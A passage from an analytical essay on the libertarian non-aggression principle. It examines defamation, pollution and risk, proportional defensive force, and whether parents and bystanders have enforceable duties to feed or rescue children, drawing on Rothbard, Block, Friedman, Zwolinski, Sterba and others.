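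His argument against defamation law is that nobody owns their reputation, which consists of opinions in other people's minds. He is right that the teacher cannot own what his neighbours think, but a law against defamation doesn't have to assume otherwise. It could forbid damaging lies to protect the teacher's livelihood, much as a law against fraud protects a buyer's money. Kinsella's argument that fraud is theft would not help the teacher, because the lie deceived his employer and the teacher did not hand over any property.

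Words can injure the body too. In 1897 an English court awarded damages to a Mrs Wilkinson after a practical joker told her that her husband had broken both legs in an accident. The shock made her vomit and left her ill for weeks. The joker did not commit a physical invasion if the term requires contact. He did if it includes any change that one person causes in another's body, but under that definition Bob would also be an aggressor if losing Susan made Jim ill with grief.

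Libertarians have a good reason to prefer the narrower definition, because it stops people from using the law to silence critics or shut down competitors by claiming to be hurt. A believer may suffer real distress over an atheist's book, and a court that tried to prevent such distress would have to censor a great deal. McLeod and colleagues add that manipulative people can fake offence more convincingly than harm. Under Rothbard's test, a judge can protect the atheist's book without weighing anyone's feelings.

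But offence is different from severe psychological injury. McLeod and colleagues define an act as harmful if it damages people's capacity to meet their needs or creates conditions that interfere with their use of it. They also treat interference with people's ability to judge what is just and to form their own idea of a good life as harm. On this definition, the man who follows his former wife harms her if she can no longer sleep or work, but the atheist doesn't harm the believer merely by offending him. The definition would be risky as a general test for aggression, since a new competitor might also leave a seller unable to support himself. A legislature could keep Rothbard's test for most purposes and add a narrow ban on deliberately causing severe psychological injury, with exceptions for competition and honest opinion. Judges would have to decide what counts as severe, but Rothbard already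 expects them to make a similar judgment about excessive noise.

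## Matters of degree: pollution, risk and defensive force

Smoke, noise, danger and defensive force come in degrees, but under the non-aggression principle every act either is or isn't aggression. Anyone who applies the principle to a factory, a driver or a shopkeeper with a gun has to decide how much smoke, danger or force is too much, and libertarians disagree about whether the principle is enough to determine that.

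### The laser and the flashlight

Friedman argues that if I fire a thousand-megawatt laser at your front door, I violate your property rights as surely as if I had used a machine gun. He then imagines dimming the beam until it is no brighter than a flashlight. The light still lands on your door without your permission, and if you have an absolute right to control your land, its brightness should make no difference. I would then also need permission to strike a match, because anyone who can see the flame from their own land, even through a telescope, is receiving light I sent there. I would even need permission to breathe out, since some of my carbon dioxide drifts onto your land.

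One reply is that only significant invasions count, but Friedman asks who decides which ones are significant. If the owner decides, a hostile neighbour can forbid me to exhale. If a court lets me shine a little light onto his property because it does no real damage, the court is judging the rule by its consequences, and the owner's right is no longer absolute.

Rothbard's exemption for radio waves does not cover the match, because it applies only to things people cannot perceive, and the neighbours can see the flame. In *Libertarianism and Pollution*, Zwolinski raises another problem with the exemption. Rothbard thought the value of a thing depends on each person's own preferences, so if an owner says radio waves spoil his enjoyment of his property because he fears cancer, Rothbard has little basis for saying they don't.

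### Rothbard's six conditions

In *For a New Liberty*, Rothbard argued that the courts should stop anyone from putting pollutants into the air. He compared people who objected that this would raise the cost of production to those who had said, before the American Civil War, that abolishing slavery would raise the cost of growing cotton. He also expected technology to help, for instance by capturing sulphur dioxide from chimneys and turning it into sulphuric acid that factories could sell.

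Nine years later, in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, he still called pollution aggression, but he would let a victim win in court only under six conditions:

1. The polluter has not already acquired a right to pollute by being there first.
2. If nobody can see, smell or otherwise sense the pollutant, the victim proves that it did actual harm.
3. The burden of proof is on the victim.
4. The victim proves that this particular polluter caused the injury.
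5. The proof is beyond reasonable doubt.
6. Only those who actually did the polluting are liable, and not, for example, their employer.

The first condition extends homesteading from land to noise and smoke. Suppose an airport opens on empty land, developers later build houses nearby, and the residents sue over the noise. Rothbard thinks they should lose, because the airport has homesteaded the right to make its original level of noise. If it gets louder, they can sue over the extra noise. A new airport beside existing houses has no such right and is liable for all its noise.

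This seems fair to people who bought their houses knowing about the planes, but it is harder on people who already owned the land and had not yet built on it. Rothbard discusses an English case of 1879, in which vibrations from a pharmacist's mortar and pestle caused no trouble next door until the neighbour, a physician, built a consulting room there. The court sided with the physician, and Rothbard thinks it was wrong to. But the vibrations were crossing the physician's land. On Rothbard's view, the physician lost the right to a quiet room without agreeing to give it up, and before he had any reason to complain. The rule also encourages a factory owner to pollute heavily before the neighbours arrive, since this enlarges the right he acquires.

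The conditions about proof make it very hard for victims to win. In most civil cases, a plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. Rothbard objects that a court that is 51 per cent sure is using force on little better than a guess, so he requires the criminal standard of proof even when only money is at stake. He also rejects statistical evidence. He says the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers does not prove that smoking caused any particular case. Someone with emphysema who lives beside a factory would have to prove that its fumes, rather than cigarettes or something else, caused the disease. Rothbard thinks a court should do nothing when it is unsure, because he considers it worse for the court to commit aggression than to let an aggressor go.

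Friedman doubts that libertarian principles can supply a standard of proof. If a court jails people whenever it is 98 per cent sure of their guilt, about one prisoner in fifty will be innocent. An absolute ban on aggression would seem to forbid this standard, but no court can be certain of guilt, so the ban would also rule out punishing anyone. Those who think 98 per cent is good enough need another principle to justify it.

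Caplan complains in *Bet On It Book Club* that Rothbard went from one extreme to the other. If a million people pollute at once, nobody can prove that any one of them caused a particular injury, so they can all keep polluting without paying. Rothbard more or less accepted this, writing that if courts applied his rules properly, the plaintiffs in air pollution cases "generally will be able to accomplish very little". He also would not let victims force polluters who had acted separately into a single lawsuit, and he considered all clean-air regulation illegitimate.

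Rothbard demanded strict proof because courts might otherwise use force on the innocent. That reason is weaker here than in an ordinary trial, where the accused may have done nothing. All million polluters sent fumes into other people's lungs, and the only doubt is whose fumes injured whom.

Rothbard did suggest a partial remedy for car exhaust. In a libertarian society, roads would have private owners, and residents could sue a road's owner over fumes that drift off it. To avoid lawsuits, the owner would set pollution rules for cars. This might work well, but it fits badly with the sixth condition. The road owner emits nothing, which is the reason Rothbard gives for not holding car manufacturers responsible. A city also has many roads, so a person with lung disease would still have to prove which road the harmful fumes came from.

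### Revolvers and overt acts

Friedman also describes a version of Russian roulette in which a player puts one cartridge in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at your head and pulls the trigger. Nearly everyone agrees that you may knock the gun out of his hand first. Zwolinski asks what we should say if the revolver holds five cartridges instead of one. The chance that it fires rises from about 17 per cent to about 83 per cent, but most people would let you stop him in both cases.

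Friedman adds empty chambers instead. If the gun has a million chambers and only one is loaded, the chance that it fires is one in a million. Ordinary activities also carry small risks of killing someone. A private pilot, for example, may fall asleep and crash through a stranger's roof. If the non-aggression principle forbids imposing any risk of injury without consent, a pilot whose plane can fly 1,000 miles must get consent from everyone within 1,000 miles before taking off.

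Rothbard answers that nobody may use force until someone else has begun an "overt act" of aggression. He quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who says the act must be more than risky. The person must intend to commit a crime, and the act must go a substantial way towards accomplishing it. This rules out force against the pilot, who intends no harm, but allows it against most gunmen, since pointing a gun at someone is an overt act.

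But many dangerous people, such as drunk drivers and builders of flimsy towers, intend no harm either. Rothbard would make the builder pay if the tower collapsed, but he would abolish building codes because they burden builders whose buildings stay up. The neighbors apparently could not force the builder to make the tower safe before it fell.

Rothbard replies that the law can only move risk from one person to another, not reduce it overall. If people must wait for an overt act before defending themselves, they face more danger from attackers but less from nervous neighbours who might shoot them by mistake. He adds that risk is subjective, so nobody can add one person's risk to another's. He is right about the trade-off in self-defence, but some rules make almost everyone safer. If a town bans firing rifles in the market square, fewer people will die there, and anyone can check this by counting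 the deaths.

Once somebody is injured, Rothbard is much stricter than the courts. In an 1896 American case, a shopkeeper facing a riot shot a plainclothes policeman who was coming to help him. The appeal court excused the shopkeeper because a reasonable man might have made the same mistake. Rothbard would have made him pay, because the policeman had not attacked him. Rothbard also says that someone who shoots at an attacker and accidentally hits a bystander has committed aggression against the bystander. Strict liability gives people a good reason to take care, but damages cannot compensate anyone they kill, and do little to deter people who could never afford them.

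### Paying for risk

Nozick suggested letting people impose some risks if they pay for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he argued that people may sometimes cross another person's boundaries without consent, provided that they compensate the person fully. He recognised that killing must remain forbidden, because nobody can compensate a person for being killed. He also saw that if anyone could break a stranger's arm for a set price, many people would live in fear, and most of them would receive no money because their arms would never be broken. And he thought people should usually ask first when they can, because the best way to find out what someone would accept is to make an offer.

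Nozick proposed a separate rule for acts that only *might* harm others. People may forbid such acts, but they must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. If a town banned cars with old brakes, for example, it might owe compensation to a driver who could not afford new ones. Nozick used this rule in his defence of a minimal state. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that this defence fails at every step. Someone who wants no state could still think that people should pay for the risks they impose.

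Suppose, for illustration, that a city has a million drivers and a million residents, and that each driver's exhaust gives each resident a 1 in 10 billion chance of dying from it each year.

- One driver can expect to cause 1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000,000 = 1/10,000 of a death a year.
- All the drivers together can expect to cause 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 deaths a year.
- Each resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of the dead.

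The city could ban driving, require individual proof before anyone has to pay, or charge drivers for the risk. In the table, a death is valued at $10 million.

| Rule | Expected deaths a year | Payment by each driver |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on imposing any risk without consent | 0 | None, but nobody drives |
| No liability without individual proof | 100 | None |
| Charge for the risk | 100, or fewer if drivers cut their emissions | $1,000, or less if they cut their emissions |

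The ban takes away the city's ambulances and delivery vans, at least until their owners can replace them with electric ones. It also treats each driver as an aggressor, although one driver's fumes will probably never kill anybody. If the law requires individual proof, 100 people die each year and no driver is held liable, because without further evidence the chance that any particular driver caused any particular death is only one in a million.

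The charge is $1,000 because each driver can expect to cause 1/10,000 of a death, and 1/10,000 of $10 million is $1,000. Valuing a death at $10 million means that people would, on average, accept $1,000 to run an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, not that anyone would sell their life for $10 million. If the city divides the money equally, each resident receives $1,000. The charge also gives drivers a reason to pollute less. If a $300 filter halves a car's fumes for a year, fitting one saves the driver $500 in charges, and if everyone does so, expected deaths fall from 100 to 50.

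The charge seems by far the best of these rules, but it is hard to reconcile with an absolute ban on aggression. A resident who would refuse any payment still has to breathe the fumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that compensation can make up for a person's loss without undoing the wrong of using them without their consent, and Nozick himself wrote that such a system uses people as means. Somebody also has to choose the figure of $10 million, and doubling it would double the charge. If the money went to the government instead of the residents, the charge would be a tax on pollution. Friedman warns that libertarians who excuse small invasions because they do no real injury will find it harder to object to taxes. A supporter of taxation can likewise say that taxpayers get back more than they lose.

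### Shooting looters

In his 1982 article on pollution, Rothbard also wrote that the law gave victims of crime far too little freedom to defend themselves. He thought they may use any force, including deadly force, to protect or recover their property until the criminal has been caught and tried, so an owner "should be able to shoot looters". He argued that a victim cannot know whether an attacker will stop short of murder. That uncertainty is a good reason to let people shoot an armed intruder in their bedroom, but not to let them shoot a looter who is running away with a television.

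Rothbard took a different view in *The Ethics of Liberty*, published the same year. He said that a shopkeeper who shoots a boy for stealing a piece of bubble gum becomes a far greater criminal than the thief, and that letting the shopkeeper do so would show "a grotesque lack of proportion". *Never a Dull Moment*, the Mises Institute's collection of his columns from the 1960s, similarly asks libertarians who want maximum force against looters whether they would execute a boy for stealing an apple.

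Dominiak and Wysocki (2023), in *Libertarianism, Defense of Property, and Absolute Rights*, turned this conflict into an argument, which runs as follows when applied to the bubble gum:

1. The shopkeeper has an absolute right to the gum.
2. An absolute right to a thing includes a right to defend it by force.
3. Nobody has a right to use force that is out of proportion to the offence.
4. The shopkeeper can stop the boy only by shooting him, which is out of proportion.
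5. So the shopkeeper both has and does not have a right to defend the gum.

Dominiak and Wysocki avoid the contradiction by rejecting the second step. The shopkeeper has to let the boy go, because the duty not to kill someone over a trifle is stronger than his right to the gum. But the shopkeeper still owns the gum and can demand compensation later, as the dock owner could after the storm. They call such a right "weakly absolute", a term from the philosopher Matthew Kramer.

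In a 2025 blog post, *Dominiak & Wysocki, "Libertarianism, Defense of Property, and Absolute Rights"*, Kinsella says he sees no insurmountable difficulty. He thinks a victim may use more force each time the aggressor resists, and may eventually kill him if nothing else will stop him. But he also says defensive force must be reasonable, and killing someone to stop a very minor offence may not be justified. This comes close to accepting Dominiak and Wysocki's conclusion, because a boy who simply runs away never gives the shopkeeper a reason to use more force.

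Block (2026) rejects the third step instead. In *Libertarianism, Property and Rights*, he argues that proportion limits punishment but not defence. On his view, if a man runs at you with a hatchet, shouting that he will kill you, you may shoot him dead. If he trips and knocks himself out before you can fire, a court should not sentence him to death. Block limits defence by "gentleness", which requires victims to use the mildest means that will work. Someone who could stop an attacker equally well with a rubber bullet or a lead one must use the rubber bullet. Block admits that Rothbard disagrees with him in the bubble gum passage, which he calls a rare deviation. He accepts that the shopkeeper may kill the child if nothing gentler would protect the gum.

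The hatchet example shows that people may do more to prevent a crime than to punish it, since prevention can still save the victim. But killing a man who is about to kill you is proportionate, so the example does not show that defence has no upper limit. Block also objects that, under a rule of proportion, a woman who could stop a rapist only by shooting him would have to submit. A supporter of the rule can reply that rape is grave enough to justify killing, even if courts should not execute convicted rapists. When Block asks whether someone facing fists may use a knife, he suggests that proportion requires victims to match their attacker's weapons, but it depends on how badly the attacker threatens to hurt them.

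Block doubts that people own something if they may not defend it. He recalls a story in which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein "gave" a student the trees they passed on a walk, on condition that the student did nothing to them and never stopped their previous owners from doing anything to them. The student plainly owned nothing, but Dominiak and Wysocki leave the shopkeeper with much more. He may lock the gum in a cabinet, grab the boy by the arm or take him to court, but he may not shoot him.

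Block then appeals to consequences. He argues that if bakers cannot protect their bread, they will stop baking and everyone will starve, and that if owners cannot remove trespassers, thousands or even millions may die. One reason to doubt this is that Americans had plenty of bread in 1982, when Rothbard complained in his article that the law did not let owners kill to protect mere property. The appeal to consequences also makes the right to kill depend on how many lives it saves, which is an odd way to defend an absolute right.

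Even Block's gentleness principle needs a way to deal with small differences in effectiveness. Suppose the shopkeeper has time either to shout or to shoot, and shouting stops 99 thieves in 100 while shooting stops them all. Because shouting does not work equally well, the principle apparently permits him to shoot the boy to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing the gum. To forbid this, Block would have to compare the value of the boy's life with the value of the gum, which is a judgement of proportion.

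### Leaving the line to custom or the courts

No general rule settles every detail, and libertarians can reasonably leave some details to judges, as Rothbard often does. He wants judges, juries or arbitrators to decide how much of a resource its first user acquires, and he says that the height of a landowner's airspace depends on the facts of each case. He is inconsistent about the standards judges should use. He rejects the "reasonable man" test in self-defence cases as vague and subjective, but he approves of a rule on noise that refers to "a person of ordinary sensibilities". He also denies that custom has any authority of its own, since killing everyone over six feet tall would be wrong even if a tribe's custom required it.

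Whether a threshold saves the principle depends on how a court arrives at it. If everyone agrees that a new airport must not keep its neighbours awake, the court may still have to choose between a limit of 45 decibels and one of 50. Either limit leaves the principle largely intact because it only makes the agreed rule more precise, just as a survey fixes the exact boundary between two fields.

By contrast, a court that lets a million people drive knows that their exhaust will kill about 100 residents a year. It allows this because driving is very useful and the risk to each resident is small. Those may be excellent reasons for letting people endanger others without their consent, but they don't follow from a rule that only forbids aggression. A judge who forbids the shopkeeper to shoot over a piece of gum is likewise weighing a life against the value of the gum.

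This is not a problem for someone who, like Zwolinski, holds only a presumption against aggression. In *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle*, he argues that a moderate principle of this kind still has important libertarian implications. Someone who wants an absolute ban can instead say that faint light and tiny risks are not aggression. The ban then has no exceptions, but only because the court has already weighed the benefits and drawbacks in deciding what counts as aggression.

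The absolutist would also have to explain why a driver's exhaust, which may kill someone, falls below the threshold when a one-dollar tax does not. The absolutist could answer that the tax collector takes the dollar on purpose, whereas the fumes are an unwanted side effect. Many people would find that distinction persuasive, but Rothbard could not easily use it because he held that accidentally shooting a bystander is also aggression.

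## Positive duties: the starving child, rescue and emergencies

Unlike the shopkeeper who shoots a boy over bubble gum, a parent who stops feeding a baby or a passer-by who watches a toddler drown uses no force. Rothbard concluded that the law may not compel either of them to help, and his conclusion about parents has embarrassed other libertarians ever since.

### Rothbard on parents

Rothbard's argument, in Mises Daily's *Children and Rights*, an excerpt from *The Ethics of Liberty*, runs as follows:

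1. People have rights over their own bodies and property, and these are rights against interference.
2. Forcing someone to do something for another person interferes with their body or property.
3. So nobody has a right to a stranger's help, and the only legal duty people owe each other is to respect each other's rights.
4. A baby owns itself from birth, so its parents may not injure or kill it.
5. But feeding, clothing and educating a child are things that parents do for it, so the law may not force parents to do them.

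Rothbard wrote that a parent "should have the legal right not to feed the child", and he applied this to every baby, healthy or disabled. He said that whether parents have a *moral* duty to keep their child alive was a completely separate question. Desyllas (2025), in *What Is The Libertarian Theory of Parental Obligations?*, notes that Rothbard elsewhere said they do. He could therefore call a parent who starves a baby wicked, but he denied that anyone may use force to make the parent feed it. He expected such cases to be rare in a free society because people who did not want their children could sell their parental rights to people who did, though this would not help a baby whose parents neither fed it nor sold their rights.

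The second step depends on Rothbard's argument for full self-ownership. If people own their bodies subject to a duty to feed their children, forcing them to do so takes nothing they had a right to withhold.

Rothbard considered two reasons why parents might have an enforceable duty to their child: the child is helpless, and the parents created it. Many of his replies come from *The Law of Omissions and Neglect of Children* (Evers 1978). He replied to the argument from helplessness that one person's need cannot impose a duty on another, and that even if it could, it would not explain why the duty falls on the parents rather than on somebody else.

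He had more objections to the argument from creation. It would excuse a mother who had conceived through rape, as well as step-parents and guardians, who did not create the child. Parents will always be their child's creators, so it is unclear why their duty should end when the child grows up. A scientist who made a human being in a laboratory would apparently have to support it. Poor parents might have to starve themselves to pay for a sick baby's treatment, and Rothbard saw no principled point at which the duty would stop. Someone who pulls a child from a burning car in which its parents have died has, in a sense, given it life, but Evers thought that making the rescuer raise the child would be "monstrous involuntary servitude".

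Most of these objections work only if helplessness and creation are separate reasons. Someone could instead argue that parents owe support because they brought a helpless person into existence. Creation then explains why the duty is theirs, and helplessness explains why it usually ends at adulthood. The rescuer is different because he found the child in danger and left it safer. Most people would probably say that the scientist should look after the baby he has made. How much parents must sacrifice is a harder question, but Rothbard left many other limits to the courts, including how much noise a neighbour must put up with.

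Rand also defended the ban on initiating force, but she wanted the law to make parents support their children, according to a note in *Objectivists on Positive Parental Obligations and Abortion* (Kinsella, 2011). The note adds that Rothbard remarked on their disagreement.

### The trespasser with bread

Zwolinski thinks Rothbard's conclusion refutes the view that nobody may ever enforce a positive duty. He first says that the non-aggression principle implies there is nothing wrong with letting your three-year-old starve, which overlooks Rothbard's distinction between legal and moral duties. His second version avoids this mistake. Under the principle, a neighbour who climbs over your fence to bring the child a piece of bread is trespassing, so she is the aggressor and you may presumably throw her out.

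Rothbard could reply that children have an absolute right to run away and that their parents may not drag them back. This protects a twelve-year-old but not a baby. He also considered voluntary abandonment a plausible reason for taking a child from its parents, and Evers wrote that parents who abandon a child may not stop an outsider from supporting it. If refusing to feed a baby counts as abandoning it, the neighbour may take over. But Rothbard rejected "child neglect" as a reason for removing children, and his examples of neglect included failing to provide proper food. It is also unclear how a right to care for the child would give the neighbour a right to cross the parents' land.

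### Three ways to protect the child

In *Zwolinski on the NAP* (Mises Wire), David Gordon calls the objection nonsense. He says that starving someone who cannot leave is murder, that a killer need not touch his victim, and that owners are not despots on their own land. The charge of murder clearly fits a kidnapper who locks a man in a cellar without food. It also seems to fit a parent who bars the door against the neighbour, since the parent is then keeping the child from food it would otherwise get.

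The case is less clear if the parent leaves the door open and goes on holiday. The baby still cannot leave, but only because it cannot walk. To call this murder, Gordon has to say that failing to feed a baby is a way of killing it, which Rothbard denied. Most people will agree with Gordon, but defending Rothbard this way requires changing his position.

Smith is more willing to say that Rothbard was wrong. He thinks that guardianship, like a contract, creates an enforceable duty that people take on voluntarily. A guardian has the right to decide how a baby is fed and raised, and to keep outsiders from interfering. Since she doesn't own the baby, she has that right only because she has agreed to keep the baby alive. She may give up the role, but only after making a good-faith effort to find a replacement, just as a pilot may not resign in mid-flight. If she leaves the baby to starve, she loses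 the right to keep others away, and the neighbour may bring it bread.

Smith also says that such a guardian commits murder, which requires a further argument. If she has the right to exclude outsiders only on the condition that she feeds the baby, then she should lose that right when she stops feeding it, but it doesn't follow that she has killed anyone. The example of the pilot supplies the missing argument, but it relies on the fact that his passengers will die as a result of where he has taken them, as well as on his agreement to fly.

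A parent might also never accept the role. A woman could give birth alone, tell nobody and walk away without claiming any right over the baby. The economist Steve Horwitz, in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Parental Rights and the Obligation to Care*, treats taking a baby home from hospital as a public declaration that one will look after it, and describes neglect as a breach of contract with "the rest of us". He adds that parents who do not want a child they created must find somebody who does. But a woman who has made no declaration has not broken a contract, so her duty to find another carer must come from having created the child. Desyllas objects that the theory also excuses any father who decides not to volunteer, and that libertarians usually reject the idea of an unwritten contract with society.

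Desyllas prefers to base the parents' duty on their having put the child in peril. People are responsible for the foreseeable results of their actions, and parents foreseeably bring into existence someone who will die without care. The child did not consent to this, so the parents must look after it until it can look after itself, whether or not they wanted a child. He credits Kinsella with the best-known libertarian version of the argument, which compares having a child to pushing someone into a lake.

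This view is attractive because it derives a positive duty from a negative one. Long (1993), in *Abortion, Abandonment, and Positive Rights*, imagines Frieda speeding round a corner in her Lamborghini while Roscoe is crossing the road. Roscoe has only a right not to be run over. But Frieda can respect that right only by turning the wheel, so she has an enforceable duty to turn it. Even Evers accepted duties of this kind. He thought that someone who accidentally starts a fire in a building must try to help the people still inside, and that a surgeon who has cut a patient open must sew him up again.

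Evers nevertheless denied that parents create peril, and some libertarians argue that parents benefit their child by giving it life. Desyllas answers that if I take you up in my plane, hand you a million dollars and parachute out, the gift does not cancel my duty to land the plane. The example shows that benefits do not always cancel duties, but you were safe on the ground before I took you up, as the person by the lake was safe on the bank, whereas a baby was never safe anywhere before its parents conceived it.

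Long partly avoids this difficulty by starting from birth rather than conception. A woman who voluntarily gives birth moves the child from a place where her body keeps it alive to one where it will die unless somebody feeds it, so its condition can be compared with an earlier, safer one. This argument doesn't cover fathers, who do not move the child anywhere. To include them, one has to say that creating a needy person is itself a way of endangering someone. That seems plausible, but it extends the idea of endangerment well beyond the case of the lake.

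### A stranger's drowning child

Suppose that a toddler you have never met falls into a shallow pond as you walk past, and that you could pull her out and only get your shoes wet. Gordon, Smith and Desyllas can all condemn a parent who lets a child starve, but none of their arguments gives you an enforceable duty to save this toddler, because you are not confining her, you never agreed to be her guardian and you did not put her in the water. Long says that a bystander who does nothing lets someone die, whereas a pilot who bails out kills his passengers.

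Evers would not force anyone to finish a rescue, even one they had begun. He discusses a swimmer who gets within five feet of a drowning man, recognises him as an enemy and turns back. Other people on the beach may have stayed where they were because they expected the swimmer to succeed. Evers still thought the swimmer had violated nobody's rights, because people have no right to have their expectations met.

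Rothbard could agree that walking past the drowning child is wicked, so the pond case counts against his view only if somebody may use force to bring about the rescue. Suppose a woman in a wheelchair is on the bank, and the only rope belongs to a man who will neither throw it nor lend it to her. Most people would surely let her snatch it. Many would also let her threaten him if nothing else would make him throw it. Under an absolute ban on aggression, she would be wrong to do either.

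Evers answers such cases with others in which forcing someone to help seems wrong. He takes several from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In one, music lovers kidnap you and connect your kidneys to a dying violinist, who will recover if you stay connected for nine months. In another, a sick woman will die unless the film star Henry Fonda crosses the country to lay his cool hand on her forehead. Evers concludes that needing help to survive does not give anyone a right to it. But nine months in bed and a flight across a continent are much larger burdens than getting your shoes wet. The examples show that need does not always create a right to help, but they leave open whether it does when helping is almost no burden.

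He also argues that a duty to rescue cannot be universal, quoting the legal scholar Robert Hale. Few people are near enough to help a man who falls into a river, and if several are, they would get in each other's way if they all jumped in, whereas everyone can refrain from assault at the same time. But as the discussion of Molyneux's test showed, everyone can obey a conditional rule at once, such as "help if you safely can and nobody else is helping".

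### Abortion and evictionism

Abortion raises the same questions, because a fetus needs another person's body to survive. In *Contra Rothbard on Abortion and the Beginning of Human Life*, Block describes his theory, evictionism, as a compromise between Rothbard, who supported abortion rights, and the former congressman Ron Paul, who opposes them. Block believes that a fetus is a person from conception, but that an unwanted one is trespassing in the woman's body. She may therefore remove it if she uses the gentlest means available. If it can survive outside the womb, she may evict it but not kill it.

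Dominiak and Wysocki (2025), in *Evictionism Is Either Redundant or Contradicts Libertarianism*, accept for the sake of argument that the fetus is a trespasser and ask what eviction involves. If it means only removing the fetus without killing it, the woman may then leave it to die, and Block's evictionism would add nothing to the familiar view that killing is wrong and letting die is permissible. If eviction also means keeping the fetus alive, for instance in an incubator, the woman has a positive duty of the kind that Block says libertarians must reject.

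Block bases his answer on what it means to abandon property. In *Libertarianism, positive obligations and property abandonment* (2004), he asks whether a mother who abandons her baby must at least leave it on the church steps. He argues that she must tell others the baby is available, because owners have not abandoned something until they have done this. Dominiak and Wysocki reply that failing to abandon something is not a crime. If I throw away a chair without telling anyone, on Block's account I still own it.

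Block also says that keeping a baby from people who would look after it is equivalent to murder. Dominiak and Wysocki answer that this might wrong the would-be carers, but it would wrong the baby only if the baby had a right to their care. They add that if notifying the carers is the only way the mother can avoid obstructing them, she has a positive duty to notify them after all. That is true, but Frieda's duty to turn the wheel shows that such a positive duty need not conflict with a ban on aggression.

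Dominiak and Wysocki acknowledge that a duty arising from putting someone in peril might also avoid their dilemma, but leave that question for another paper. Even libertarians who believe in such duties disagree about abortion. Desyllas infers that abortion after consensual sex is unjustified, because the parents' duty begins at conception. Long thinks that a woman may withdraw her consent to the use of her body at any time, as she may during sex, and that ending a pregnancy is then a form of self-defence.

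### Sterba's argument from liberty

James Sterba, a political philosopher at Notre Dame, has tried to show that libertarians' own ideal of liberty supports a right to welfare. Narveson and Sterba, in *Are Liberty and Equality Compatible?* (2010), start from the same ideal: each person should have as much freedom from interference as is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. In Sterba (2015), *Libertarianism on the Brink*, the example is a society in which the rich have more than they need and the poor, through no fault of their own, cannot meet their basic needs. The argument then has five steps:

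1. If the rich stop the poor from taking some of their surplus, they interfere with the liberty of the poor.
2. If the poor take it, they interfere with the liberty of the rich to spend it on luxuries.
3. A society cannot protect both liberties, so it has to choose.
4. Morality cannot demand an unreasonable sacrifice. It is unreasonable to ask the poor to go without what they need to live, but not to ask the rich to go without luxuries.
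5. So the rich may not stop the poor from taking what they need.

Sterba's argument begins with a duty of the rich not to interfere with the poor, so nobody can dismiss it by denying that positive duties exist. He then argues that this freedom from interference leads to a positive right to welfare, which distant peoples and future generations share, and eventually to roughly equal use of resources.

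Narveson (2015), in *Sterba on Liberty and Welfarism*, replies that a duty not to harm people does not imply a duty to help them, and that Sterba conflates the two. He adds that if the minimum Sterba wants is low, a libertarian society would easily provide it, and if it is very high, perhaps no society could. The claim about a low minimum is a prediction about how rich and generous a libertarian society would be, so it does not settle what a hungry person may do if the prediction is wrong.

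The distinction between harming and helping does not answer the first version of Sterba's argument either, as Long (2016) points out in *Comment on Narveson/Sterba Exchange*. A guard who pulls a starving man away from a full barn is doing more than failing to help him. Narveson can say that the guard is protecting the owner's property, but Sterba is asking why property rules should allow the owner to exclude the starving man.

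According to Sterba, Narveson once conceded in public that, before anyone has property rights, harm "cuts both ways", but said the poor were the first to do harm. Sterba answered that this depends on who acts first. If the poor take the surplus, they deprive the rich of it, and if the rich use it up, they deprive the poor. Narveson replied that he could not see how producing luxuries harmed anyone. He has a point if the rich made the goods themselves, because the poor would not otherwise have had them. But this is a reason to let producers keep what they make, so it relies on a theory of property as well as on the value of liberty.

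Long thinks Sterba has the same problem. If the poor are exercising a liberty when they take from the rich, so are the rich when they take from the poor. To favour the poor, Sterba has to add that some liberties matter more than others, or that some sacrifices are unreasonable. Those premises may be true, but they are not part of libertarianism. Long also suspects that most real conflicts are between poor people who produce things and rich people who don't, so a rule favouring producers would usually help the poor.

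Vallentyne, in *Equal Negative Liberty and Welfare Rights*, explains why liberty alone cannot decide whether people in need may use land that someone else owns. One possible rule gives the first person to claim some land full ownership of it. Another adds an exception that lets people use the land when they cannot otherwise meet their basic needs. In those cases, the first rule leaves the owner free to use the land, while the second leaves the people in need free to use it. Neither rule gives people more freedom overall, so a believer in equal liberty could adopt either.

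Sterba has therefore shown that libertarians may accept a right of the needy to take from the rich, but not that they must. That right would allow Zwolinski's neighbour to bring a loaf across the fence for the starving child without becoming an aggressor, but it would not oblige anyone to wade in and save the toddler in the pond.

### Whether a duty to aid has a limit

Many libertarians reject a duty to perform even easy rescues because they fear that accepting it would lead to further duties. Block argues that somebody in the world is always in dire need. If need gives people a claim on others, he says, that person can demand help from everybody and nobody may refuse, so "none of us can call our lives our own". In an earlier passage that Desyllas quotes, Block warned that once libertarians accept any positive obligations, rights to food, shelter and medical care will soon follow.

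Desyllas replies that a duty parents acquire by their own actions does not imply this, since the rest of the world did not create their child. Someone who believes in a duty to save the toddler cannot give that reply. Zwolinski gave a broader answer in 2026, writing that most moral theories that recognise duties to help limit them according to how near the person in need is, what the helper is able to do and how much the helper would have to sacrifice. Rescuing a drowning child at your feet is different from devoting your life to relieving a distant famine. On his view, Block has assumed that any claim on other people must be unlimited.

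Zwolinski is right that a duty can have limits, but he doesn't explain why each of these limits is justified. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that distance makes no moral difference, so someone who should ruin a pair of shoes to save a nearby child should also give the price of the shoes to save a distant one. Many distant children need saving, so these small costs add up. A cap on the total anyone must give would stop the duty from taking over people's lives, though it would be hard to say exactly where to set it.

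There are also practical reasons to enforce nearby rescues and leave distant aid to conscience or taxation. A court can usually tell who was standing by the pond and whether they could have helped, but it cannot determine which of a billion people should have saved a particular child in a famine. This would explain a legal difference between the two cases even if Singer is right about morality.

### What the law requires

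English and American common law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers. Evers quotes the legal scholar Francis Bohlen, who explained in 1908 that someone who does active harm leaves the victim worse off, whereas someone who merely fails to help does not. In a 1907 Michigan case, a man called Beardsley spent the weekend in his apartment with a woman while his wife was away. The woman took drugs and fell into a coma. With his wife due home, Beardsley had a friend move the woman to another apartment, and she died. An appeal court overturned his manslaughter conviction because he had no legal duty to look after her.

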